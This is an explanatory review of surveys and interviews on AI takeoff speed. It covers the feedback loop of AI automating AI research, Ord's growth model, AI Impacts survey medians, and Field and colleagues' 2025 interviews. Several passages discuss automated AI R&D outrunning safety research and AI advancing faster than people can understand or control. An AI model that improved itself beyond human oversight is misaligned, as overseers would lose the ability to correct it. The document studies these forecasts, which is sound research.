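# Expert and Forecaster Opinion on AI Takeoff Speed

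## What does a forecast of takeoff speed predict?

Takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, and takeoff speed is how quickly that happens. The starting point is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches skilled people at nearly all non-physical work. The end point is superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined takeoff speed as the time between the two points, and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra still calls that the classic definition in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (2026). Nobody has observed a takeoff, so beliefs about its speed rest mostly on judgement, helped by models and a few early measurements.

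People care about takeoff speed because it determines how long everyone else has to react. Cotra gives a military example in which one country reaches AGI six months before its rival. If those six months turn into a lead of centuries in weapons technology, the leader can probably impose its will on everyone. If AGI speeds up research only a little, the lead remains about six months. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord (2026) worries that if AI speeds up its own development, it could outrun safety research and public deliberation. He adds that larger jumps from one model to the next would leave society no chance to learn from the harm that moderately capable systems do.

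### The feedback loop

Most arguments for a fast takeoff start from a feedback loop. AI systems speed up AI research by doing part of the work, such as writing code and running experiments. Faster research produces better and often cheaper AI, so a company can run more copies of it. Those copies do a larger part of the research, which speeds it up further. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965, in a passage that Ord quotes. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design still better machines. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

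Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Seventeen expected AI to take over AI R&D gradually. In their view, AI would first speed up researchers, who would still check its work. It would later handle whole sub-tasks while people chose the direction, and eventually run complete research cycles. One professor said the human becomes the bottleneck at that last stage.

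Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the development of its own successors. It can happen without an intelligence explosion, which is a loop in which each round comes faster than the last, so that years of progress fit into months. Ord counts as recursive self-improvement even cases where people still do almost all the work or where the gains soon fade, and by that definition it is well under way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting literature, reserves the term for systems that can automate all or nearly all of AI research and development, a much more drastic change than an AI that writes code for its makers.

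A little mathematics shows why the loop need not explode. Let *A* stand for the ability of AI systems. The simplest model that Ord discusses makes the speed of improvement depend on the ability already reached:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = kA^r$$

Takeoff speed depends on *r*, which measures how much faster progress becomes as ability grows. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If *r* is 1, every later doubling also takes a year, and growth is exponential. If *r* is ½, the next doublings take about 17 months and then 24, even though AI is improving AI the whole time. If *r* is 2, they take six months, then three, then six weeks, and ability reaches infinity by the end of the second year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects literal infinity; some limit would stop the growth first. He also points out that moving from one model to its successor takes time, and that unless this time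 shrinks towards zero, ability cannot reach infinity in a finite time, however large each improvement is. Much of the disagreement over takeoff comes from different guesses about *r* and about how much real-world bottlenecks, such as computing power and slow experiments, limit the pace at which AI improves AI.

### Timeline and takeoff

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some level of ability, and it doesn't indicate how fast AI will improve afterwards. Two people might both expect AGI in 2030, while one expects superintelligence by 2031 and the other not until 2050. A survey that collects only AGI dates would record them as agreeing, even though their dates for superintelligence are 19 years apart. A third person who expects AGI in 2045 and superintelligence in 2046 has the latest AGI date of the three, but expects superintelligence four years before the second person does.

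Cotra thinks the main disagreement is now about how quickly AI will transform the physical world after AGI arrives. A decade ago people disputed whether AGI was twenty years off or more than a century. By early 2026 even people with little fear of an AI catastrophe often spoke of five or ten years. She suspects that many of them expect AGI soon but think AI will take a very long time to transform the physical world. She has no survey to support this, but it would explain how people can agree on when AGI will arrive and still disagree about nearly everything else. Some forecasters publish separate forecasts for AGI timelines and takeoff speed. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding and presents its takeoff forecasts alongside them.

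Forecasts of takeoff speed are harder to compare because they define the start and end of takeoff differently, which changes its length. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, uses "AGI" for a system at about the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) instead uses "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) in its survey questions, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Definitions of superintelligence, the end point, also differ. The AI Futures Project defines it as AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* defines it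 as a system that reliably beats tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years, and does so in perhaps a tenth of the time.

Someone who measures takeoff from the level of the median human to that of the research field will therefore report a longer takeoff than someone who expects the same future but uses a higher starting point and a lower endpoint. Cotra sees this kind of bias in practice. People with the very shortest timelines tend to mean something milder by AGI, which makes their takeoff look slower than it is.

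The meanings of "fast" and "slow" have changed over time. AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI experts, lists Bostrom's original categories: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Cotra describes today's "slow" view as one in which the world becomes unrecognisable within years of AI automating science, which Bostrom would have called moderate.

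### Four measures of speed

Forecasters have answered questions about four different quantities, and a number means little until one knows which of them it refers to.

The most direct prediction is of **the time from AGI to superintelligence**. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported an early survey in which experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. On Metaculus, a website where volunteers post forecasts, the user casens (2021) posted a similar question, *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, and the estimate was 32.6 months in October 2025. The second estimate is much shorter, but the two have different starting points, since a "weak" AGI is an easier target than high-level machine intelligence.

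Some authors measure takeoff from a point before AGI. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy mainly estimates the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, by economic value, and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was three years, and he guessed less than one year for the step from AGI to superintelligence. People cite both numbers as "Davidson's takeoff speed".

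Forecasters can also express takeoff speed as **a multiple of the past rate of AI progress**. This requires a unit of progress, and the usual one is effective compute, the amount of computation that older algorithms would need to match a new model's ability. If a new model uses twice the computing power of its predecessor, and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, effective compute has risen fourfold. METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI systems, used this unit in a pilot survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Forecasters estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

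METR calls this a threefold acceleration, which sounds milder than it is. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year. At that rate it grows a millionfold in six years, and fitting that growth into two years takes a thousandfold increase each year. The example also shows that the definition of an intelligence explosion Field and colleagues gave their interviewees is loose. It ended in "exponential growth in AI capabilities", but effective compute already grows exponentially, so on this measure an explosion requires the growth rate itself to rise.

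Something similar has happened on a small scale. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability. The acceleration seems to coincide with the arrival in 2024 of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and Epoch's researchers warn that progress on other kinds of tasks may not have sped up as much.

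**The pace of technological progress** is a broader measure. Cotra takes the average rate of progress over the last twenty years in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft, and asks how many years of progress at that rate each calendar year would bring if AI did all the intellectual work of the scientists in those fields. Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about a related claim, that the feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that a century of progress in a decade is likely. In their illustration, if the century after 1925 had taken ten years, people would have walked on the Moon in mid-1929. They expect mathematics and computer science, which need little besides thought and simulation, to advance much faster than drug development and particle physics, where experiments are slow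 or expensive.

The last of the four is **economic growth**, which is the easiest to check afterwards. Davidson considered measuring how many years it takes for annual growth in world output to rise from 5% to 30%. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test that many forecasters have adopted. Under this test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff would involve far faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

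A forecaster can expect a fast takeoff on one of these measures and a slow one on another. In the classic fast view that Cotra describes, AI improves itself to an extraordinary level within months while physical technology hardly changes, because all the early progress is in software. New machines and materials come afterwards. Open Philanthropy's report allows that AI's abilities could grow explosively with little effect on output, or with a much delayed one. According to Cotra, many sceptics expect no takeoff in technology at all and think automated research would make science modestly faster or just stop it from slowing down.

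The opposite mismatch can also occur. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, an essay about Christiano's test, describes an economy in which AI's contribution grows gradually but is too small to notice until AI is almost ready to transform everything. Suppose AI accounts for a thousandth of world output and doubles every year, while the rest grows at 3%. After five years, AI is still under 3% of the economy and total growth is below 6%. After ten years, AI makes up over two-fifths of output and the whole economy is growing by about 45% a year. AI's growth rate stayed constant throughout, but an economist watching only GDP would have seen little change and then explosive growth.

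### Reading the numbers, and whose they are

Most of the figures that follow are medians. Half of a group's answers are above the median and half are below, so a few extreme answers have little effect on it. (Metaculus publishes a median that gives recent forecasts more weight.) But a median doesn't show how widely the answers vary. In October 2025, the median on a companion Metaculus question, about the wait between weak AGI and a superintelligent "oracle", was 22.4 months, and the range given with it ran from 5 months to 159 months, which is more than thirteen years.

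A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event assuming that another has happened. Nearly all takeoff forecasts assume that AGI arrives, so a person who doubts that it will arrive soon can still expect a fast takeoff once it does. Conditional forecasts can also help show where people disagree. In METR's pilot, the median expert gave a 20% chance of threefold acceleration and the median superforecaster gave 8%. When both groups assumed that AI had outdone human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the figures became 20.5% and 18%. Most of the gap seems to have been about whether AI would get that good at research. The groups also disagreed about the consequences. Superforecasters put the chance of each extreme event on METR's list, such as world energy use doubling or halving in a year, below 0.5%, while experts put it above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold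 acceleration did not close this gap. Only eight experts and ten superforecasters took part, so these results are only suggestive.

Superforecasters are people with a measured record of unusually accurate predictions. Those in METR's pilot had either finished in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament run by a US intelligence research agency or scored well on a public forecasting site. They are practised at weighing evidence and at not being swayed by a compelling story. But they earned their records mainly on questions about politics and economics that resolved within a year or so, and nobody knows how well their skill transfers to an event with no precedent.

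Machine-learning researchers have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They know the technology and how its past advances came about, and Grace and colleagues say this puts their own respondents in a good position to make educated guesses. But they are not experts in forecasting or in the non-technical forces that affect what happens to an invention. Those at the leading companies also see unreleased models and know how much of the research AI already does, which academics mostly have to infer from outside.

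Safety researchers, who study how advanced AI could go wrong and how to prevent it, have thought longest about takeoff and built many of the models of it. People who find a fast takeoff plausible are presumably more likely to enter the field, so agreement among safety researchers is weaker evidence than agreement in a random group would be. Economists can draw on a long record of how earlier technologies raised output and what held them back, but they have no special knowledge of what the next AI model will be able to do. Company leaders have that knowledge and know their companies' spending plans, but they also have products to sell and investors to persuade. Governments and international scientific panels mostly weigh other people's evidence. Their statements tend to come late and be carefully worded, and are most useful for showing what a large, divided group of experts is willing to sign.

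## What have surveys of machine-learning researchers found about an intelligence explosion?

Machine-learning researchers have mostly considered an intelligence explosion a serious possibility, but unlikely to follow quickly from human-level AI. In surveys from 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and an 80% chance within thirty years. A smaller survey from 2012 and 2013 found similar doubts about a quick takeoff. All four surveys took place before the reasoning models of 2024, so they may not reflect what researchers believe now.

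### The survey of 2012 and 2013

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 answers. They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". They asked respondents to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and to estimate the chance of "machine intelligence that greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions" within two years and within thirty years of that point.

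| Group | Answers | Median, within 2 years | Median, within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 10% | 60% |
| Attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 15% | 90% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 5% | 55% |
| The 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 | 5% | 50% |
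| All | 170 of 549 | 10% | 75% |

According to the paper's summary, experts expected superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI, but that result depends heavily on who answered. People from the conferences on artificial general intelligence supplied 42% of the answers, and they had attended because they wanted the field to return to building general AI. The most-cited authors thought superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI was no more likely than not.

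Respondents also disagreed widely. The standard deviation of the thirty-year answers was 35 percentage points. Answers spread evenly from 0% to 100% would have had a standard deviation of about 29, so many people must have answered near one end or the other. Some people who found the subject misguided did not answer. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a keynote speaker at one of the conferences, called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. To find out whether such refusals had skewed the results, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not responded, but only three then answered, which was too few to tell.

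The paper appeared on a preprint server in 2025, but its figures are older, as the answers to one question show. Only 40% of respondents included artificial neural networks, on which all of today's leading systems run, among the research approaches that might contribute most to HLMI. Cognitive science was the most common choice, at 48%.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led a series of much larger surveys. In 2016 and 2022 her team wrote to authors at NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. In 2022 they contacted a random half of the previous year's authors, and 738 answered. In October 2023 they added four publication venues and wrote to everyone whose address they could find. Grace and colleagues report that 2,778 of the 18,459 people with working addresses (15%) answered. The team offered each respondent $50. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that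 the invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that people worried about AI risk would have no special reason to take part.

These surveys define HLMI more strictly than Müller and Bostrom did, because it must cover every task, not just most professions. HLMI counts as achieved once someone could build such machines, even if no one uses them. Grace's team asked three questions about what might happen after that, and AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the wording.

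Respondents read a short version of the feedback-loop argument. It begins "If AI systems do nearly all research and development", and concludes that in less than five years the loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Respondents rated how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct" by choosing one of five bands.

Respondents assumed that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would exist at some point. They estimated the chance that the pace of technology worldwide "will dramatically increase (e.g. by a factor of ten)" because of AI within two years of HLMI, and within thirty years.

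**Superintelligence.** Respondents estimated the chance that AI would be "vastly better than humans at all professions", on the same assumption and over the same two periods. In this question, AI counted as vastly better if it was either far more capable or far cheaper.

The medians hardly changed over seven years. The number of answers is in brackets.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
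| The argument is broadly correct | 41–60% (232) | 41–60% (386) | 41–60% (299) |
| Technology dramatically faster within 2 years of HLMI | 20% (225) | 20% (339) | 20% (298) |
| Technology dramatically faster within 30 years | 80% (225) | 80% (339) | 80% (297) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 2 years of HLMI | 10% (213) | 10% (371) | 10% (281) |
| AI vastly better than humans within 30 years | 50% (214) | 60% (371) | 60% (282) |

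The January 2024 preprint gives the longer period in the superintelligence question as 20 years in the text but 30 in the table. The table is correct, because the original survey question used 30 years, and Grace and colleagues corrected the text in the October 2025 journal version.

Only about 300 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023 answered each question, because the team showed each question to a random subset of them to keep the survey short. According to Grace, an average of 96% of those who saw a question answered it.

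### Why does the median give a quick speed-up only 20%?

In 2023, 53% of those who rated the argument gave it at least about even odds of being correct, but the median estimate of the chance of dramatically faster technological progress within two years of HLMI was 20%. Details of the answers and the wording explain most of this apparent contradiction.

To begin with, support for the argument was weaker than "53%" suggests. AI Impacts published the full spread:

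| How likely the argument is to be broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even chance (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

29% called the argument for an intelligence explosion likely or quite likely, while 47% called it unlikely or quite unlikely. The median therefore lies near the bottom of the middle band, at about 43% if answers within that band were evenly spread. With 299 respondents, the sampling error is about six points in either direction, so we can't be sure that most researchers at these venues gave the argument about even odds or better.

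The two questions also cover different lengths of time. The argument covers up to five years, while the technology question asks about two years and thirty years. The median answers of 20% for two years and 80% for thirty suggest a figure for five years, but it depends on how the probability rises in between. The five-year figure is 26% if the probability rises in a straight line, and 40% if each doubling of the time adds the same number of percentage points. The second figure is close to the 43% for the argument.

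Finally, a person can accept the argument without expecting a speed-up soon after HLMI. The argument applies once AI does nearly all research and development, and its conclusion is only that progress "could" become ten times faster. HLMI requires only that someone could build the machines. A researcher might think the feedback loop would work, but that companies and laboratories would take several years to hand their research over to AI. That researcher could, without contradiction, give the argument a 60% chance of being right and a speed-up within two years of HLMI a 20% chance.

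Grace and colleagues blur this distinction in the preprint. One chart caption presents the ratings of the argument as beliefs about whether technology will become ten times faster within five years of HLMI, but they didn't ask respondents that. Read that way, the ratings do conflict with the 20%.

People contradicting themselves can't explain the 2023 results, because nobody received more than one of the three questions. It might have played some part in 2022, when at most 738 people gave 1,096 answers to the three questions, so at least 179 must have answered more than one. The medians don't show whether those people's answers were consistent.

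The superintelligence answers are harder to explain. In the usual account of an intelligence explosion, AI becomes far better than people and technology speeds up as a result. Yet respondents thought dramatically faster technology within two years was twice as likely as vastly superhuman AI. They may have expected huge numbers of roughly human-level systems to be enough to speed up research. They may also have found "all professions" a demanding standard, since AI with only a modest lead in one profession would fail it. But HLMI is by definition cheaper than human workers, and the question counted vastly cheaper AI as vastly better, so anyone who expected the cost of running AI to keep falling quickly should probably have answered more than 10%. Some respondents may have overlooked that part of the definition.

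Another result from 2023 might help explain why researchers doubted a quick explosion. Grace's team asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade if any one of five inputs had been halved. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computing would have slowed progress the most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it the least. Automating AI research mainly multiplies researcher effort, so someone who thinks effort matters little should expect a weak feedback loop. This evidence is shaky, however, because unusually many people answered 0% or 100%, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some misunderstood the question.

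### Why did the medians hold still?

While these medians stayed the same, the forecast date for HLMI became much earlier. Grace and colleagues report that the year by which respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey, and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

These results are consistent because the takeoff questions measure time from the arrival of HLMI. The release of ChatGPT and GPT-4 gave researchers good reason to expect human-level AI sooner, but much less evidence about what would happen afterwards.

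The questions were also poor at detecting small changes. The argument question used bands about twenty points wide, so the median could have risen from 43% to 55% without changing the table. People tend to give round numbers when they estimate probabilities. If many answer exactly 20%, the median can stay at 20% even when many other answers change.

It is also unclear how firmly respondents held these views. Grace reports that only about 10% said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Many of the others probably made a quick estimate about something they had rarely considered. The medians may be stable partly because people new to the question tend to give similar answers. Müller and Bostrom's respondents also gave superintelligence a 10% chance within two years, though their survey defined both HLMI and superintelligence less strictly.

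Other answers suggest that researchers did come to expect faster progress, but in the years before HLMI. Between 2022 and 2023, the expected dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry or fixing security flaws, moved earlier by an average of one year, while the date for HLMI moved earlier by thirteen. The average gap between AI doing one of these tasks and reaching HLMI therefore shrank by about twelve years. In 2023, respondents gave AI an even chance of researching and writing a high-quality machine-learning paper by about 2042, only five years before their date for HLMI.

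These gaps are a kind of takeoff forecast, although they measure takeoff from below human level. They also depend on how the question is worded. Respondents asked when all occupations, instead of all tasks, would be automated gave a date of 2116, which would make the gap far longer.

Most respondents also believed that progress had already sped up. In 2016, 67% said their own area of AI had advanced faster in the second half of their time working in it than in the first, as did 56% in 2022 and 60% in 2023. The median respondent in 2023 had worked in their area for five years, so this is mostly a judgement about the recent past. The speed-up might have come from more money and computing power rather than from AI helping to improve itself.

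### The chance of an explosion by a given year

The 20% forecast is conditional on HLMI arriving, so estimating the chance of an explosion by a given year also requires the chance that HLMI arrives in time.

The 2023 survey gives a rough idea of the difference this makes. As a group, respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027. If the 20% applies whatever the arrival date, the chance that HLMI arrives by 2027 and a dramatic speed-up follows within two years is

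$$0.10 \times 0.20 = 0.02$$

or 2%. The same calculation for HLMI by 2047 gives 10%. The total chance of a dramatic speed-up by 2049 would be higher than that, because if HLMI came in 2030, a slower takeoff would still have nearly twenty years to get going.

This calculation is only an illustration, because different people answered the two questions and someone who expects HLMI early may also expect a faster takeoff. The HLMI dates also assume that science continues without major disruption. But the calculation shows that when researchers moved their HLMI forecast from 2060 to 2047, the implied chance of an explosion by mid-century rose, even though every takeoff median stayed the same.

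### Surveys since 2023

AI Impacts ran another wave of the survey in 2024. Grace wrote in October 2025 that the results were coming soon, but in May 2026 the AI Impacts blog listed no post about them. The newest published answers to the three questions therefore date from October 2023, when AI did far less of the work in AI research than it does now.

In a more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked what rate of progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current one and 38% a faster one. Opinion may have shifted towards caution since then, but the two surveys asked different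 questions, so the figures can't show by how much. They also don't show how fast researchers now expect takeoff to be. Someone may want to slow AI down because they expect an intelligence explosion, or because they worry about harms that would arise without one.

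## How do company researchers, academics and safety researchers differ?

Researchers at the leading AI companies tend to see a clear path to AI that can do AI research, while academics more often think it will take a breakthrough. The best evidence for this comes from only 25 interviews, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Nobody appears to have surveyed safety researchers about takeoff speed. Surveys of them cover when AGI will arrive and how dangerous it will be.

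### The interviews of 2025

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers and interviewed 25 of them. They found seven through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through workshops at two machine-learning conferences, and the other ten through recommendations from earlier interviewees and contacts from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study.

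Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company (xAI, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic), and four more had previously worked at one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. The other five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

Severin Field interviewed each person for 40 to 60 minutes and promised anonymity. He asked how AI might change the rate of AI progress, and whether people expected an intelligence explosion. Just before that, he asked whether they had read *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's scenario in which AI goes from roughly AGI to superintelligence within a year, and described it to those who didn't know it. This may have led some people to judge the idea of an intelligence explosion by one very fast version of it. His list of questions did not ask how many months or years takeoff would last.

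Field then read the transcripts and labelled the recurring ideas. To count how many people held each position, the team gave the transcripts one at a time to Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and asked it to classify them. Field alone developed the labels, so nobody knows how often a second reader would have disagreed with him. At least one count looks unstable. Field and colleagues write in their abstract that 17 of the 25 expected companies to reserve their best research systems increasingly for internal or government use, but in their results the figure is 10 of the 20 people who gave a clear answer, with six others giving mixed ones.

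Seventeen people described three stages that differ in who directs the work, but not necessarily in speed. One company researcher imagined coding five times faster with tools that people still supervise, and three to five times faster once AI handled whole sub-tasks. Predictions for the period after full automation, when takeoff in the usual sense would begin, diverged.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason (18 transcripts) was that it would make all the other risks worse. In 17 transcripts, people worried that AI would advance faster than society could understand or control it. A random sample would probably have named automated AI research less often, because many of these interviewees had written about the subject and all had just spent much of an hour discussing it.

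The ranking also isn't a forecast of a fast takeoff. Sixteen people voiced technical doubts about explosive growth, and at least 11 of them must still have ranked automated research among the worst risks. These views are consistent, because a person can worry about something they consider unlikely, or think that even a modest speed-up would be hard to manage.

### Where did companies and universities disagree?

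The clearest split was over whether today's methods will lead to automated AI research. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, reports that of the 21 people who gave clear answers, 12 expected current trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Most of the company researchers took this view. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles, while former company researchers had mixed opinions. *What I Saw Around The Curve*, an attendee's account of a 2025 AI conference, describes a similar "general lab belief" that no barriers remain on the path to AGI, though the writer calls it a bit maximalist.

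The doubters mostly thought AI lacked something that more training wouldn't supply, such as memory, creativity or research taste. One PhD student argued that current language models couldn't produce an idea that changes the direction of a field. One difficulty is that nobody can reliably recognise such ideas in advance, which makes it hard to train a model to have them.

Not everyone fitted the pattern. One professor saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. A company researcher criticised the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected a much more gradual process.

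This split is mainly about whether and how AI will reach the start of takeoff. Field and colleagues also report that academics were more sceptical about explosive growth afterwards, but they don't give a count for each group. Sixteen people voiced such doubts. The study included only nine academics and five people from other companies and nonprofits, so at least two of the sixteen must have been current or former frontier-company researchers.

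The wording may also have affected the answers. Field and colleagues give two definitions of an intelligence explosion, a loose one based on exponential growth and a stronger one that refers to "explosive growth in AI capabilities beyond our comprehension". A person could easily accept the first and doubt the second. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

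### Why might they disagree?

Many interviewees thought company researchers were more confident because they had seen the progress for themselves. One said that people inside the companies remember that the arguments against further progress from two and four years earlier turned out to be wrong. If companies start keeping their best systems to themselves, academics, who already have to judge from outside, will have even less evidence.

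Former company researchers offer a weak test of this explanation. They saw much of the same progress, so if experience were the main cause, they should still mostly agree with their old colleagues, but their views were mixed. However, there were only four of them, and they may have left before the most impressive results or because they already had doubts.

Interviewees also pointed out that people who believe in the technology are more likely to leave academia for a company. That would produce the same split even if working at a company never changed anyone's mind. A single round of interviews can't distinguish between the two explanations. Doing so would require interviewing the same researchers before they joined a company and again a few years later.

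Sceptics tended to mention the companies' incentive to exaggerate for investors. Deliberate hype is a poor explanation for these interviews, because they were anonymous and nobody could attract investment with an unsigned remark. But people may still have come to believe what their employer needs to be true.

Company employees have also expressed concern in public. In July 2026, staff of the leading companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). This seems an unlikely way to promote a product, although warning that a product is powerful can also advertise it.

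The statement describes a "real risk" that AI will advance too fast to understand or control, but also says that the size of the acceleration is hard to predict. Some signatories went further, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming intelligence explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But only 9.8% of staff at Anthropic, 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google and DeepMind signed, according to a count in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026). Those percentages include staff who do no research, and because the statement is not a survey, people who didn't sign may still have agreed with it.

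The last explanation is academic culture. The professor who saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work also said that academics treat scepticism as a sign of competence. A PhD student said that people who raise the idea of an intelligence explosion risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Fear of ridicule should matter less in an anonymous interview, so the academics' doubts were probably sincere. But academic culture could still discourage people from thinking about the subject. All the company researchers said they regularly discussed it at work, while academics often said they had given it little thought.

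These explanations may all be partly right. The groups also differed in seniority, as all the company interviewees were research scientists, while more than half of the academics were PhD students. Location may also explain some of the apparent gap between companies and universities. A professor from China said that people on the social network Weibo thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and interviewees with European perspectives described more scepticism in Europe than in Silicon Valley.

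The sample of seven company researchers and nine academics is too small to separate these factors. If one company researcher changed their mind, the share for that group would move by 14 percentage points. Field and colleagues also sought out people with contrarian views, which is a good way to collect arguments but means the proportions don't estimate opinion in the whole field.

### What did earlier interviews find?

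Two smaller studies help separate whether AI can take over research from how much faster research would then go.

For *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) asked eight researchers from companies, nonprofits and universities what they expected from AI over the next five years. Two expected AI to do little for their research, and one person called a productivity gain of 20–50% an extremely optimistic upper bound. Four expected helpful assistants that would fully automate few tasks. The other two thought AI agents would write code and run experiments from a plain description, possibly automating half or more of their current work.

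All eight agreed that engineering, such as writing and debugging code, would drive automation in that period. They differed over when AI would become good enough, and listed weaknesses including unreliability, shallow reasoning, and difficulty with novel or open-ended problems. Progress in coding since then has been closer to what the optimists expected. By June 2026, according to Nolan, Anthropic's models were writing the large majority of the code the company added to its codebase.

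In March 2024, for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), Jared Leibowich, Nikola Jurkovic and Tom Davidson asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each employee, each with that employee's skills but thinking 30 times faster. This would give the company 900 times as much intellectual labour. Its computing power for experiments would keep growing at the usual rate, and it would get the extra computing power needed to run the copies.

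Their estimates measure takeoff speed as a multiple of the past rate of AI progress:

| Researcher | Normal progress, and how long it would take | Implied speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years in 2 years | 1.5 times |
| 1 | 10 years in 4–5 years | 2–2.5 times |
| 1 | 30 years in 10 years | 3 times |
| 2 | 5 years in 18 months | 3.3 times |
| 3 | 60 years in 3 years | 20 times |
| 4 | 3 years in 0.3 years | 10 times |
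| 4 | 10 years in 3–4 years | 2.5–3.3 times |
| 5 | 3 years in 1 year | 3 times |
| 5 | 10 years in 1–2 years | 5–10 times |

All these speed-ups are far smaller than the 900-fold increase in labour. The researchers' main reason was limited computing power. Most thought the company would still have to wait for experiments to run, and one said their field already had a backlog of experiments. Others thought AI could get much more out of the same computers by avoiding mistakes and choosing better experiments.

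The researchers also disagreed about whether the speed-up would last. The fourth researcher's answers imply that it would fade quickly, with the first three years of progress taking under four months and the next seven taking about three years, although the researcher stressed that the estimates were very uncertain. The first and fifth researchers' answers imply that progress would keep getting faster. This resembles the disagreement about *r* in Ord's model.

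The interviewers described copies with ordinary human skills and did not mention more capable copies replacing them. The estimates may therefore leave out part of the feedback loop, which would make them too low as forecasts of takeoff. On the other hand, the interviewers found these five people through their own professional networks, and think they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick progress. Even within this group, the estimates ranged from 1.5 to 20 times, so working at an AI company is a weak predictor of how fast a takeoff someone expects.

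### What do safety researchers think?

In February 2026, 59 people answered a survey before the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in AI safety and the study of existential risk. The median respondent gave AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance by 2033. AGI here meant AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, including physical jobs, better and more cheaply than people. The three years between those dates reflect uncertainty about when AGI will arrive and don't indicate how long takeoff would last.

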